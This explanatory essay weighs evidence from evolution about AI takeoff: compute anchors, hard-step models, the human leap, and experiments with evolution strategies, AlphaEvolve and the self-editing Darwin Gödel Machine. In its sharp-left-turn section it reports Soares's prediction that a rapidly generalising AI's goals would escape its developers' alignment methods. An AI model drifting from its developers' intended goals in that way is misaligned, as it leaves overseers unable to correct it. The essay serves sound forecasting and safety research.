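Better algorithms could close part of the gap instead, and Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly because she underestimated how fast they would improve. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was nearer 200%. Combined with growth in computation itself, this made the effective computation available for training grow 10.7-fold a year, not 3.6-fold. If that continued, the equivalent of 10⁴¹ FLOP would be available in about 14 years. Using the newer growth rates in Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model moved its forecast for human-level AI from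 2043 to 2030. The evolution anchor contributed little to the error because, as Astral Codex Ten found, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, leaving the forecast close to what the middle ones alone would have given.

AI companies have achieved a great deal with much less computation than evolution used. Based on Cotra's figures, training Grok 4 took as much computation as the world's animals perform in 50 seconds. Evolution produces nothing noticeable in that time, but AI systems trained on this sort of scale already match or surpass experts at many tasks.

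Part of the explanation must be that gradient descent searches far more efficiently than evolution. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the critics in Ahuja and Schmidt's review, cut the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. But language models also learn from text written by people, whom evolution had to produce first, so training doesn't have to repeat everything evolution did. For the tasks AI has mastered, 10⁴¹ FLOP was at least a hundred trillion times too high. The overestimate may be smaller for the abilities AI still lacks, since those could need the most computation.

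These totals bound the computation needed to reach human-level AI, but they are little help in predicting how fast AI would improve afterwards, because evolution has not produced anything far more intelligent than people.

### What if we were lucky?

All of these estimates assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a universe where intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, which was part of Chalmers's reason for caution, evolution's success on Earth may not be evidence that success was likely. If success was very unlikely, a computer would have to simulate many planets, or one planet for much longer.

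Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as all intelligent beings. Suppose echolocation exists either on 1% of the planets that have intelligent beings or on all of them. Bats show that it exists on ours, which is 100 times more likely under the second hypothesis and is therefore evidence for it. But intelligence exists on all such planets whether it evolves easily or not, so the fact that it evolved here is no evidence either way.

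The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it required extreme luck, so SIA makes easy evolution that many times more probable. For someone who accepts SIA, this would outweigh almost any evidence from biology, even evidence that favoured extreme luck by a trillion trillion to one.

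That is strong support for the evolutionary argument, but it comes almost entirely from the rule rather than from facts about evolution. The rule also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. People who reject SIA have to base the argument on parts of the evolutionary record that the selection effect doesn't distort.

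### Octopuses and crows

One such part is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. Our existence guarantees that every necessary step happened once among our ancestors, but not that any of them happened elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants also developed impressive intelligence separately.

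Evolution therefore doesn't seem to need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to the brain of a crow. But it might have needed luck to produce the worm's nervous system. Nervous systems like ours evolved only once, and the worm's might have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. In slides on the same question, Shulman lists this possibility and two others. Human intelligence might also evolve fairly easily, or the hard step might be the last one, from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to ours.

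The absence of a second human-level species doesn't show which of these is right. Humans have driven many animals extinct and occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need, so the first species to reach human-level intelligence may usually prevent a second from doing so. Crow brains might also work in a way that can't be extended to human level, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to most other problems.

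### Clues from timing

The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence probably takes much longer to evolve, typically, than a planet stays habitable, so most planets like ours become uninhabitable before it appears. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion more. Carter saw no obvious reason for the time intelligence takes to evolve to be close to the time a planet stays habitable. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would expect to have appeared earlier.

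The same reasoning limits how many lucky steps evolution could have needed. A step is hard if it would typically take longer than the planet stays habitable. In the simplest model, hard steps must happen in order, and each has a small, constant chance of happening in any period. The chance of completing n of them within a time t is then proportional to tⁿ. Intelligence appeared on Earth about 80% of the way through the habitable period. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it appears that early is 0.8ⁿ. This is 21% for seven hard steps, the figure Hanson calculated, but about 1% for twenty and two in ten billion for a hundred. Evolution is therefore unlikely to have needed hundreds of lucky steps.

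The model limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. Hanson compares them to locks that a burglar has an hour to pick by trial and error. If we hear only about burglars who succeeded, all the hard locks seem to have taken about the same time, even one that would normally take a million years. A single step that hard would make one planet's computation far too low an estimate.

Erdil tried to turn this into a correction for Cotra's anchor. He used a model in which Hanson estimates that about one planet in 10²⁰ produces an expanding civilisation, after roughly six hard steps. With six hard steps, the chance of success rises with the sixth power of the time, so one run about 2,000 times as long would make up for those odds with far less computation than 10²⁰ runs of the original length. Erdil put the correction at no more than six powers of ten, which would raise the anchor to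 at most 10⁴⁷ FLOP. He also argued that no correction might be needed, if everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart on average, so that period probably contains none.

Under SSA, the record gives the evolutionary argument what Shulman and Bostrom call "perhaps moderate support". It is evidence against the need for a long series of lucky accidents, or for great luck to get from the first nervous systems to the brains of crows and elephants. It also suggests that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, though it can't rule out a single one.

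## What the rise of humans shows about sudden gains in ability

During those six million years, the descendants of an ape came to do science and engineering, the only known case of this happening. People who expect an intelligence explosion often cite this case because the brain seems to have changed modestly while the results changed enormously. Others explain the same facts by a shift in what natural selection favoured, or by culture.

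### From apes to engineers

A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved brain tissue and counted the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. They found about 86 billion neurons in a human brain, close to what they would expect in any primate with a brain that large. She therefore describes ours as a scaled-up primate brain, though her counts don't show whether it is wired like those of other primates.

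Advanced technology came much later than large brains. Our ancestors were making stone tools at least 2.6 million years ago. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, with a brain roughly as large as today's, and lived entirely by hunting and gathering for about 96% of the time since. Farming began around 12,000 years ago and writing a little over 5,000 years ago. A good explanation of the rise of humans has to account for this delay as well as the gap between people and chimpanzees.

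### Did better brains bring diminishing returns?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each successive step in intelligence. He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years between *Homo erectus* and us. If the second step had been ten times harder than the first, it would have taken about 32 million years.

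These may not be equal steps in intelligence, however. Yudkowsky concedes that they are hard to quantify, and relies on the wider record of tools, campfires and brain sizes, which looks to him like steady or slightly accelerating progress. He then supposes that an AI improving itself would face the same difficulty at each stage as natural selection did. Natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure, but the AI would get better at improving itself as it became more capable. If constant pressure produced steady gains, the AI's gains should accelerate.

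He also argues from the brain's energy use. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscles or the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere. Human brains grew instead, so improvements in how they worked must have made more brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox: more efficient lamps can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on lighting in total.

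This is a good argument that larger brains helped our ancestors have more offspring. Yudkowsky notes that if everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, being slightly cleverer can bring many more children. But brains could have grown for that reason without making our ancestors much better at anything an AI researcher does. Brain growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and Yudkowsky infers that selection for brain size has not been strong in recent evolutionary history.

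Selection on intelligence may also have become more intense as competition between our ancestors came to depend more on brains and less on teeth. A short interval could then contain a great deal of selection, which would hide any rise in the difficulty of further improvement. Yudkowsky accepts that this probably happened to some extent. But mutations with tiny advantages rarely spread, so he argues that the improvements can't have become nearly worthless. He adds that a few hundred thousand generations are too few for a long series of changes that each depend on the one before, which fits with our brains looking like enlarged chimpanzee brains rather than new organs.

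His weakest evidence is that humans are so far ahead of other species. If returns were diminishing, he says, other species should have nearly caught up, just as many species are poisonous. But until about 40,000 years ago, our ancestors had close competitors. Neanderthals had large brains, controlled fire and made sophisticated tools. They died out, so the gap between humans and the next most capable living species is much larger than the lead our ancestors had over them.

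Human evolution refutes the claim that every steady gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. Our ancestors didn't need brains a hundred times larger than an *Australopithecus* brain to reach human intelligence. It is much harder to use the same evidence to estimate how fast AI would improve.

Yudkowsky compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture. He argues that engineers who could build *Homo erectus* should need relatively little extra work to build a human, and he would be astonished if the first task took eighty years and the second another ninety. But AI hasn't developed in that order. Developers have systems that write most of their companies' code, and they never built an artificial ape along the way. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this, using chess programs as his example. For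 AI of this kind, the order in which abilities evolved is a poor guide to how much work remains.

### What was evolution selecting for?

Christiano offered a different explanation in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. These abilities overlap only slightly with what a chimpanzee needs, so it shouldn't be surprising if simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at them. The blog post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument" and says it had received little engagement for such an influential idea.

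A car maker that has spent decades improving top speed and ignoring fuel economy might need only a few easy changes to double the distance its cars travel on a litre. The sudden gain would come from the earlier neglect, and engineers couldn't expect to double fuel economy again as easily. Christiano thinks something similar happened with human technology. He finds humans clearly better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved to do, but not by nearly as much as at developing technology.

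Natural selection could also have favored technological ability only weakly, even after technology became useful. Selection acts mostly on individuals, and a person who teaches the whole group gets only a small part of the benefit. But AI developers try to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve fairly continuously.

His argument explains the human leap without requiring large returns to general intelligence, but it leaves open whether AI developers also neglect something important. According to a reply on the Alignment Forum, under the heading *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, it is almost obvious that simple changes could have made chimpanzees better at accumulating culture, since humans did evolve. The reply's question is whether people would overlook comparable changes to AI.

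AI developers sometimes miss large gains that are easy to get. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised a model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from about 18% to 79%. The model already had the ability. But researchers found this trick within a few years of building such models, and others adopted it almost at once. Because developers are looking for improvements, they probably miss fewer large gains than an undirected process like natural selection, and miss them for less time.

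### The cultural explanation

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success mainly to knowledge that accumulates over generations, and much less to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They copied local people by eating a fern called nardoo, but didn't follow all the steps that made it safe. They grew weaker as they kept eating it, probably because it destroyed their vitamin B1, and both men died. The explorers were as intelligent as anyone, but they didn't know the full preparation method, which no single person had worked out.

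Henrich also draws on an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and cause and effect, but far better at learning from a demonstration. This suggests that children develop a talent for learning from others before any great advantage in solving problems alone, although toddlers' brains are still growing and adults would have done better on every test.

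If knowledge has to survive from one generation to the next, a small change in how well people learn can eventually make a large difference. If each generation adds 5% to the knowledge it inherits but forgets 6%, knowledge shrinks. If it forgets only 4%, knowledge grows by 1% a generation, doubles in about 70 generations and increases twentyfold in 300, or about 7,500 years. People who forget 4% may be barely more intelligent than people who forget 6%. As in the growth models, the outcome depends on which side of a threshold the process is on.

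The history of farming also fits the cultural account. A commenter on *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a blog post by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, points out that farming began independently in six places. By then the populations of the Americas and Eurasia had been separated for thousands of years, so the trigger can't have been a new mutation that spread through the whole species. The commenter thinks early *Homo sapiens* was only moderately more capable than other human species, and that farming is a better candidate for a sudden change. A common explanation for the timing is that the climate became warmer and more stable after the last ice age.

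Human success depends on the brain as well as culture. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have never acquired full human language, let alone engineering. It makes little sense to ask what share of our success comes from brains and what share from culture, because the effect of each depends on the other.

The cultural account does affect whether the leap could happen again. If people gained most of their power by crossing a threshold for accumulating knowledge, AI trained on that knowledge starts out past it. Yudkowsky replies to this objection that we may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, since people share knowledge slowly through speech and writing, while AI systems could copy whole skills to one another. He grants that the first 1% might matter more than the other 99%. But the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing had, which would be odd if one early threshold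 accounted for nearly everything. He is right that nobody has shown the big thresholds are all behind us, but there is also no demonstration that another one is close.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of MIRI introduced the phrase "sharp left turn" in 2022 for a leap he predicted in AI abilities. Training would gradually improve a system until it acquired a very general way of thinking, after which its abilities would grow much faster and spread to many fields at once. Soares also predicts that methods for keeping the system's goals in line with its developers' wishes would stop working at that point. The precedent is human history, in which natural selection slowly built the human brain and people then went from stone tools to spacecraft with little further genetic change.

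In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that this leap had a cause that AI training lacks. For millions of years, animals learned throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learned was lost when they died. Natural selection slightly changed the mix of genes from one generation to the next, and each new generation started learning from scratch.

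Culture allowed people to pass on some of what they learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one per generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learned reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Human progress therefore took off without any sudden improvement in the brain, because people already learned quickly and could finally build on what earlier generations had learned.

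AI developers put most of a project's computation into training one large model, which keeps what it learns, rather than running billions of steps of learning and deleting the result before each small change to the design. Pope grants that companies usually train each new model from scratch, but each one uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old work would save little. If every model takes ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together took only about 11% as much as the newest, so developers have no billionfold waste of learning to recover.

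The figure of 100,000 is unreliable. It counts a change to a few connections in one brain as equal to a change to a species' genes, and the ten-thousandth is an assumption. It also can't describe human culture in general, because tools changed slowly for most of the past 300,000 years. But the argument requires only a very large difference between the two rates, which is hard to dispute for recent centuries.

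Pope still thinks AI could take off quickly, because AI systems might do a growing share of AI research or collect their own data, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human transition, since neither would suddenly introduce a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. So even if he is completely right, he has removed one argument for an intelligence explosion but hasn't weakened the main one, which is about AI improving AI.

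### Is the human leap evidence at all?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the two processes Pope allows are very close to the ones Pope credits for the human leap. AI systems that research how to train AI resemble people working out how to teach other people, and AI systems that look for new data resemble a culture producing lessons for its children. He also argued that if human civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would surely be less worried about a leap in AI, so the leap that did happen should make them more worried.

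Pope replied by putting the disagreement in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that powerful learning systems have a general tendency to leap in ability. If humans were nearly certain to leap with or without such a tendency, because culture removed such a large obstacle, then their leap leaves the estimate at 50%. If they had only a 10% chance of leaping without it, their leap raises the estimate to about 91%. Pope believes the first case is right and that Mowshowitz's slow civilisation is close to impossible, while Mowshowitz finds it easy enough to imagine. Mowshowitz agreed that if the human leap was bound to happen, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms directly.

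Kulveit doubts that anyone knows enough to say how likely the leap was. He calls Pope's history between "speculative" and "wrong", because animals had many ways to pass on more than genes. Parents teach and offspring imitate. Mothers affect their young through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign of considerable capacity for imitation. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and animals already had the means, it is strange that such a large benefit went unused.

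Kulveit's critics answered that these channels carry too little knowledge. A dam gives young beavers a pond but doesn't teach them hydraulics, and an animal can copy a movement without learning why it works. One commenter held that only symbolic language can carry enough general knowledge to outweigh what is lost with each death. This is a strong reply on Pope's behalf, but Kulveit argued that it supports his own view, because language is just the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly.

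Kulveit illustrates the point with a fantasy world in which reciting the right 128 binary digits casts a spell that gives an ancestor a 50% advantage in fitness. The ancestors might have had ample capacity to teach their children but not known the digits. Whoever came across them first would have leapt ahead. If language or some early piece of culture worked like that, the human leap came from a discovery, and AI systems might also make discoveries that developers don't foresee. Kulveit doesn't claim that this happened, only that we can't rule it out. He is as sceptical of confident predictions of a leap as he is of Pope's confident dismissal.

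This is hard to settle with only one case. If we could study a dozen planets with technological species, we might learn whether language usually comes before the leap, or whether large brains often appear without a leap. In humans, larger brains, better tools, cooking and language developed over overlapping periods, and each probably made the others more useful. Present-day people are also a poor guide to what came first, because thousands of generations have since evolved in a world that culture had already changed. Kulveit compares them to chihuahuas, which differ from modern wolves in many ways that don't explain how wolves became dogs.

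Humans gained enormous power over the world without a radically new kind of brain, so such a gain is possible. This single case is much weaker evidence about how likely a similar gain is in machines or how long it would take. The human transition was sudden compared with 500 million years of animal evolution, but our species took about 300,000 years to get from its first members to computers, which is far too slow to count as an intelligence explosion.

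### How AI might accumulate knowledge

The comparison is more useful for asking which obstacles AI still faces. Pope is right that models keep what they learn in training, but they don't automatically keep what they learn in use. Kulveit observed that a person could explain something new to GPT-4, open a fresh chat and find no trace of the lesson. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, still describes the current approach as producing models whose parameters no longer change, and it lists continual learning among the abilities researchers are trying to add. Systems can save notes and search them later, and companies can train new models on the output of old ones. But much of what a system works out during use is still lost, much as what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Solving this problem could bring a substantial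 jump in ability, though the human record doesn't indicate how large.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes stresses a related difference. In a comment on Pope's essay, he noted that people and AlphaZero can learn without a teacher, but that the language models of the time could not. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he points out that humanity invented language, mathematics and technology without training data from outside. Pope answered that a system can teach itself only where it can tell its better attempts from its worse ones. That is easy in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematical proof, where a program can check each step. It is much harder for scientific theories or military strategies.

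Byrnes expects a future type of AI that learns more like the brain to overcome this. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that such a system might need as little as 0 to 30 person-years of further research to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence. The human brain is good evidence that a learning method this general exists. But nobody has built such a system, and the brain's existence doesn't show how close together the last few steps would be.

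Genewein and colleagues use human evolution to sort the ways in which AI could improve itself:

| Route | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Changes to DNA | Better code, model designs and chips |
| Memetic | Books, tools, teaching and science | Proofs, software, notes and training data that later systems can reuse |
| Cooperative | Division of labour | Specialised systems that free up resources for more systems and further specialisation |

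The memetic and cooperative routes can increase ability without changing the underlying design. AlphaZero, for instance, taught itself chess while its design stayed the same. Einstein built on earlier physics, but Genewein and colleagues note that he couldn't have developed general relativity if he had also had to hunt or farm to survive. They are less sure that specialisation will matter as much for AI, because today's groups of AI systems are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and benefit mostly from working in parallel.

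The largest difference is that people could not use their discoveries to redesign the genes that build their brains, as Yudkowsky argues, whereas AI systems can help to design their successors. Copies of an AI system can also share what they learn almost immediately. These differences in mechanism are the best reason the human case offers for expecting AI to improve faster than people did, because the argument doesn't require history to repeat itself.

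The mapping contains no estimate of how fast any of these routes would run, and Genewein and colleagues describe the dynamics as poorly understood. They suggest that self-improvement might fizzle out if methods for judging new systems and ideas can't keep up with the systems producing them. Human culture partly solved this problem because a bad spear or a failed harvest was hard to mistake for a good one. AI researchers have benchmarks and experiments, which give results sooner than a harvest does but are easier to misread.

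## Experiments with evolutionary and gradient search in machines

Researchers can give a blind search and an informed one the same task on a computer and count how much computation each needs, although nobody can rerun the evolution of the brain with a better search method.

### Why a slope is worth more than a score

Suppose a program can only run a network and read off the error. It can find the slope of the error for each parameter by nudging one parameter at a time. With three parameters this takes four runs, one at the starting values and one after each nudge, and with n parameters it takes n + 1. Gradient descent gets all the slopes together by working backwards through the network, a calculation called backpropagation. This takes about as much computation as three runs, however many parameters there are. For a model with a billion parameters, nudging takes more than 300 million times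 as much computation.

Searching by random changes takes more trials as the number of parameters grows. Suppose the error is shaped like a round bowl in ten dimensions, one for each parameter. The gradient points straight to the bottom, so one step of the right length gets there. A random line through the same starting point almost always misses. Moving to the lowest point on that line removes a share cos²θ of the error, where θ is the angle between the line and the direct route, and in n dimensions cos²θ averages 1/n. Each trial therefore removes about a tenth of the remaining error. After ten trials roughly 35% is left, and it takes 44 to get below 1%. With a billion parameters, the same progress would take billions of trials.

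In *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), the same handicap appears as a limit on how far a score-only search can safely move in one step:

step size ≤ P / (L × d),

where P is the number of random trials per step, d is the number of parameters and L is the steepest curvature of the error. Gradient descent can take steps of about 1/L. With 30 trials and 7 billion parameters, the score-only steps would have to be about 230 million times shorter, which makes the method look hopeless.

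In 2025, however, a group successfully fine-tuned models of that size with 30 trials per step. This probably worked because a trained network's error is almost flat in most directions, so the sideways part of a random step does little harm. The steps can therefore be far longer than in a round bowl, where every direction is steep and only tiny steps keep the sideways part from raising the error too much.

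*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) contains a theorem showing that when the effective rank is small, the slowdown depends on it and not on the number of parameters. The effective rank is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. *DPZero* (2023) gives an example in which the second-largest curvature is half the largest, the third-largest is a third of the largest, and so on. A model with 7 billion parameters would then have an effective rank of only about 23.

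It is uncertain whether real language models are like this, because their effective rank takes too much computation to work out. The theorem is also about fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already works. The evidence for mostly flat landscapes comes from well-trained networks, so gradient descent may have made the later blind search easier.

Blind search could therefore be less efficient by anything from a small factor to a factor of hundreds of millions, depending on the landscape. This makes it hard to say how much to reduce the estimates of evolution's computation to account for its inefficient search.

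### Evolution strategies

The 2025 group used an evolution strategy. The program makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to the parameters of each copy, and scores them all. It then updates the original:

new θ = θ + α × average of (Rᵢ × εᵢ).

Here θ stands for all the parameters, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Rᵢ is that copy's score relative to the average, and α sets the step size. Copies that score below average are also useful, because the update moves away from their noise. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that in very large networks, the update approaches the gradient if the noise is small enough. The method is then closer to a rough, computationally intensive measurement of the gradient than to a different kind of search.

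*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Tim Salimans and colleagues, made the approach popular. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and adjusts itself to get more reward. The evolution strategy did about as well as reinforcement learning in simulated control tasks and video games, though it needed more trials. It was easy to run on many machines at once because they only had to send one another their scores. But the networks in this research had a few million parameters at most, and most researchers assumed the method would fail on language models with billions.

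Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, using a number puzzle called Countdown. For example, a model given 100, 50, 6 and 3 has to make 950, and one solution is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They fine-tuned seven models with an evolution strategy and with two standard kinds of reinforcement learning, and gave every method the same number of scored attempts. The table shows five of the seven models.

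| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy performed best on all seven, and in most cases it matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth of the attempts. The researchers tuned reinforcement learning's settings separately for each model but used the same settings throughout for the evolution strategy.

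These results don't show that blind search beats gradient descent. Reinforcement learning has no exact gradient here either, because the program's check of whether an answer is right isn't differentiable, so both methods have to learn from scores. Reinforcement learning adds randomness at every word of an answer, whereas the evolution strategy adds it once per copy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this makes the evolution strategy's signal less noisy. Countdown is also a single, narrow task.

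For direct comparisons with gradient descent, Qiu and colleagues point to earlier work on much smaller networks. An evolution strategy with a large enough population came close to gradient descent on an image network of about three million parameters. A genetic algorithm, which relies on mutation and selection without the averaging step, did worse than a standard gradient method at fine-tuning 9.5 million parameters of a language model.

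Training a language model from scratch without gradients is harder still. Sarkar and colleagues did it with a method called EGGROLL, which needs less computation for each trial. Adding noise to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters normally takes almost 17 million random numbers for each copy of the model. EGGROLL builds the noise by multiplying two thin strips of random numbers, which can take as few as 8,192, and lets the copies share much of their computation. With large populations and models of billions of parameters, it trained about a hundred times faster than the older approach.

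With 1,048,576 copies per update, their language model needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of text, while a model trained by gradient descent needed 3.58. These results aren't directly comparable, because the two networks had different designs and a million trials take far more computation than one round of backpropagation on the same text. Both results are also poor by current standards, since good models need about one bit or less. The experiment shows that a language model can be trained from scratch using only scores, even if it works entirely in whole numbers, which backpropagation handles badly. But this took a huge population, whereas 30 copies were enough for fine-tuning.

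In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) then cut the number of trials for each random direction from two to one. They tested the new version in fourteen fine-tuning experiments on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Given equal time, it did better than the old version in eleven and significantly worse in none.

### Mutations that make sense

Random changes to a program's text nearly always break it, so researchers trying to evolve programs had to write rules for which changes to allow, and good rules are hard to design. A language model can instead read the program and generate a change that has some chance of working.

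Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a system of this type from Google DeepMind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls it a loop that "mimics natural selection". It runs as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function.
2. The system picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others for inspiration.
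3. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background the person has provided.
4. A language model suggests edits to the parent. A small, fast model supplies most of the suggestions and a stronger one adds occasional better ones.
5. The system runs the edited program and scores it, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
6. It stores the program and its scores, then returns to the second step. The database keeps a varied collection as well as the top scorers.

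DeepMind's previous system, FunSearch, used small language models and needed millions of suggestions to evolve a function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve uses better models, needs only thousands of suggestions, and can evolve hundreds of lines. The systems also differ in several other ways, so better models don't account for all of the improvement. In a more controlled test, Novikov and colleagues removed one component of AlphaEvolve at a time and found that good suggestions and selection both contributed. Results on matrix multiplication got worse when they used only a small model, and also when they switched off evolution and repeatedly asked the model to improve the same starting program.

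The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers. The school method uses 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method handles the 2 × 2 case with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that uses 48, which Novikov and colleagues report as the first improvement in 56 years for methods of this kind. The program that AlphaEvolve evolved to find this method was itself a gradient-based search, and over 15 rounds of edits the language model changed how that search started, moved and measured its error. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

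Other improvements were used to develop AI. AlphaEvolve sped up an important routine for training Google's Gemini models by an average of 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures suggest that even an infinitely fast version of the routine would have saved only about 5% of the training time. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines also recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

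AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so AI improved its own training in a closed loop. But a 1% saving barely helps the next Gemini suggest better improvements. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report, lists many later gains. The system now regularly helps to design Google's AI chips, and in two days it found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its large models. These are Google DeepMind's own success stories, and the report doesn't count failures. The gains look like separate improvements to different components, as in the temporary spurts of the growth models, and nothing in them suggests that one gain made the next larger. Better underlying models improve AlphaEvolve's results, but those models come mostly from work outside the loop.

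The approach works without Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### Agents that edit themselves

AlphaEvolve works on programs that people give it, whereas the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) works on its own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was supposed to change itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result.

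The system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs from its tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the copy can still edit programs, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

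After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues describe the fees for using the language model as significant.

They also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the edits, even after better agents had been produced, and its gains soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent, so a bad change could hold back every later version. The full system could recover from such setbacks because it kept an archive of earlier agents. Twice in the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored below its parent, and a search that kept only improvements would have abandoned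 that line. Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria likewise depended on earlier mutations that didn't yet let them use citrate.

So the gains did compound to some extent, since improved agents were better at making further improvements. But the improvements were all in the code around the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stayed the same throughout. The agents learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The second change improves accuracy partly by using more computation. The finished agent was about as good as the best open-source agent designed by people, and worse than the best private ones.

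With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the finished agent scored 59.5% and the original agent scored 19%. The improvements therefore work with other models, and a better model can raise the score further. But self-editing didn't produce that better model, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving the agent.

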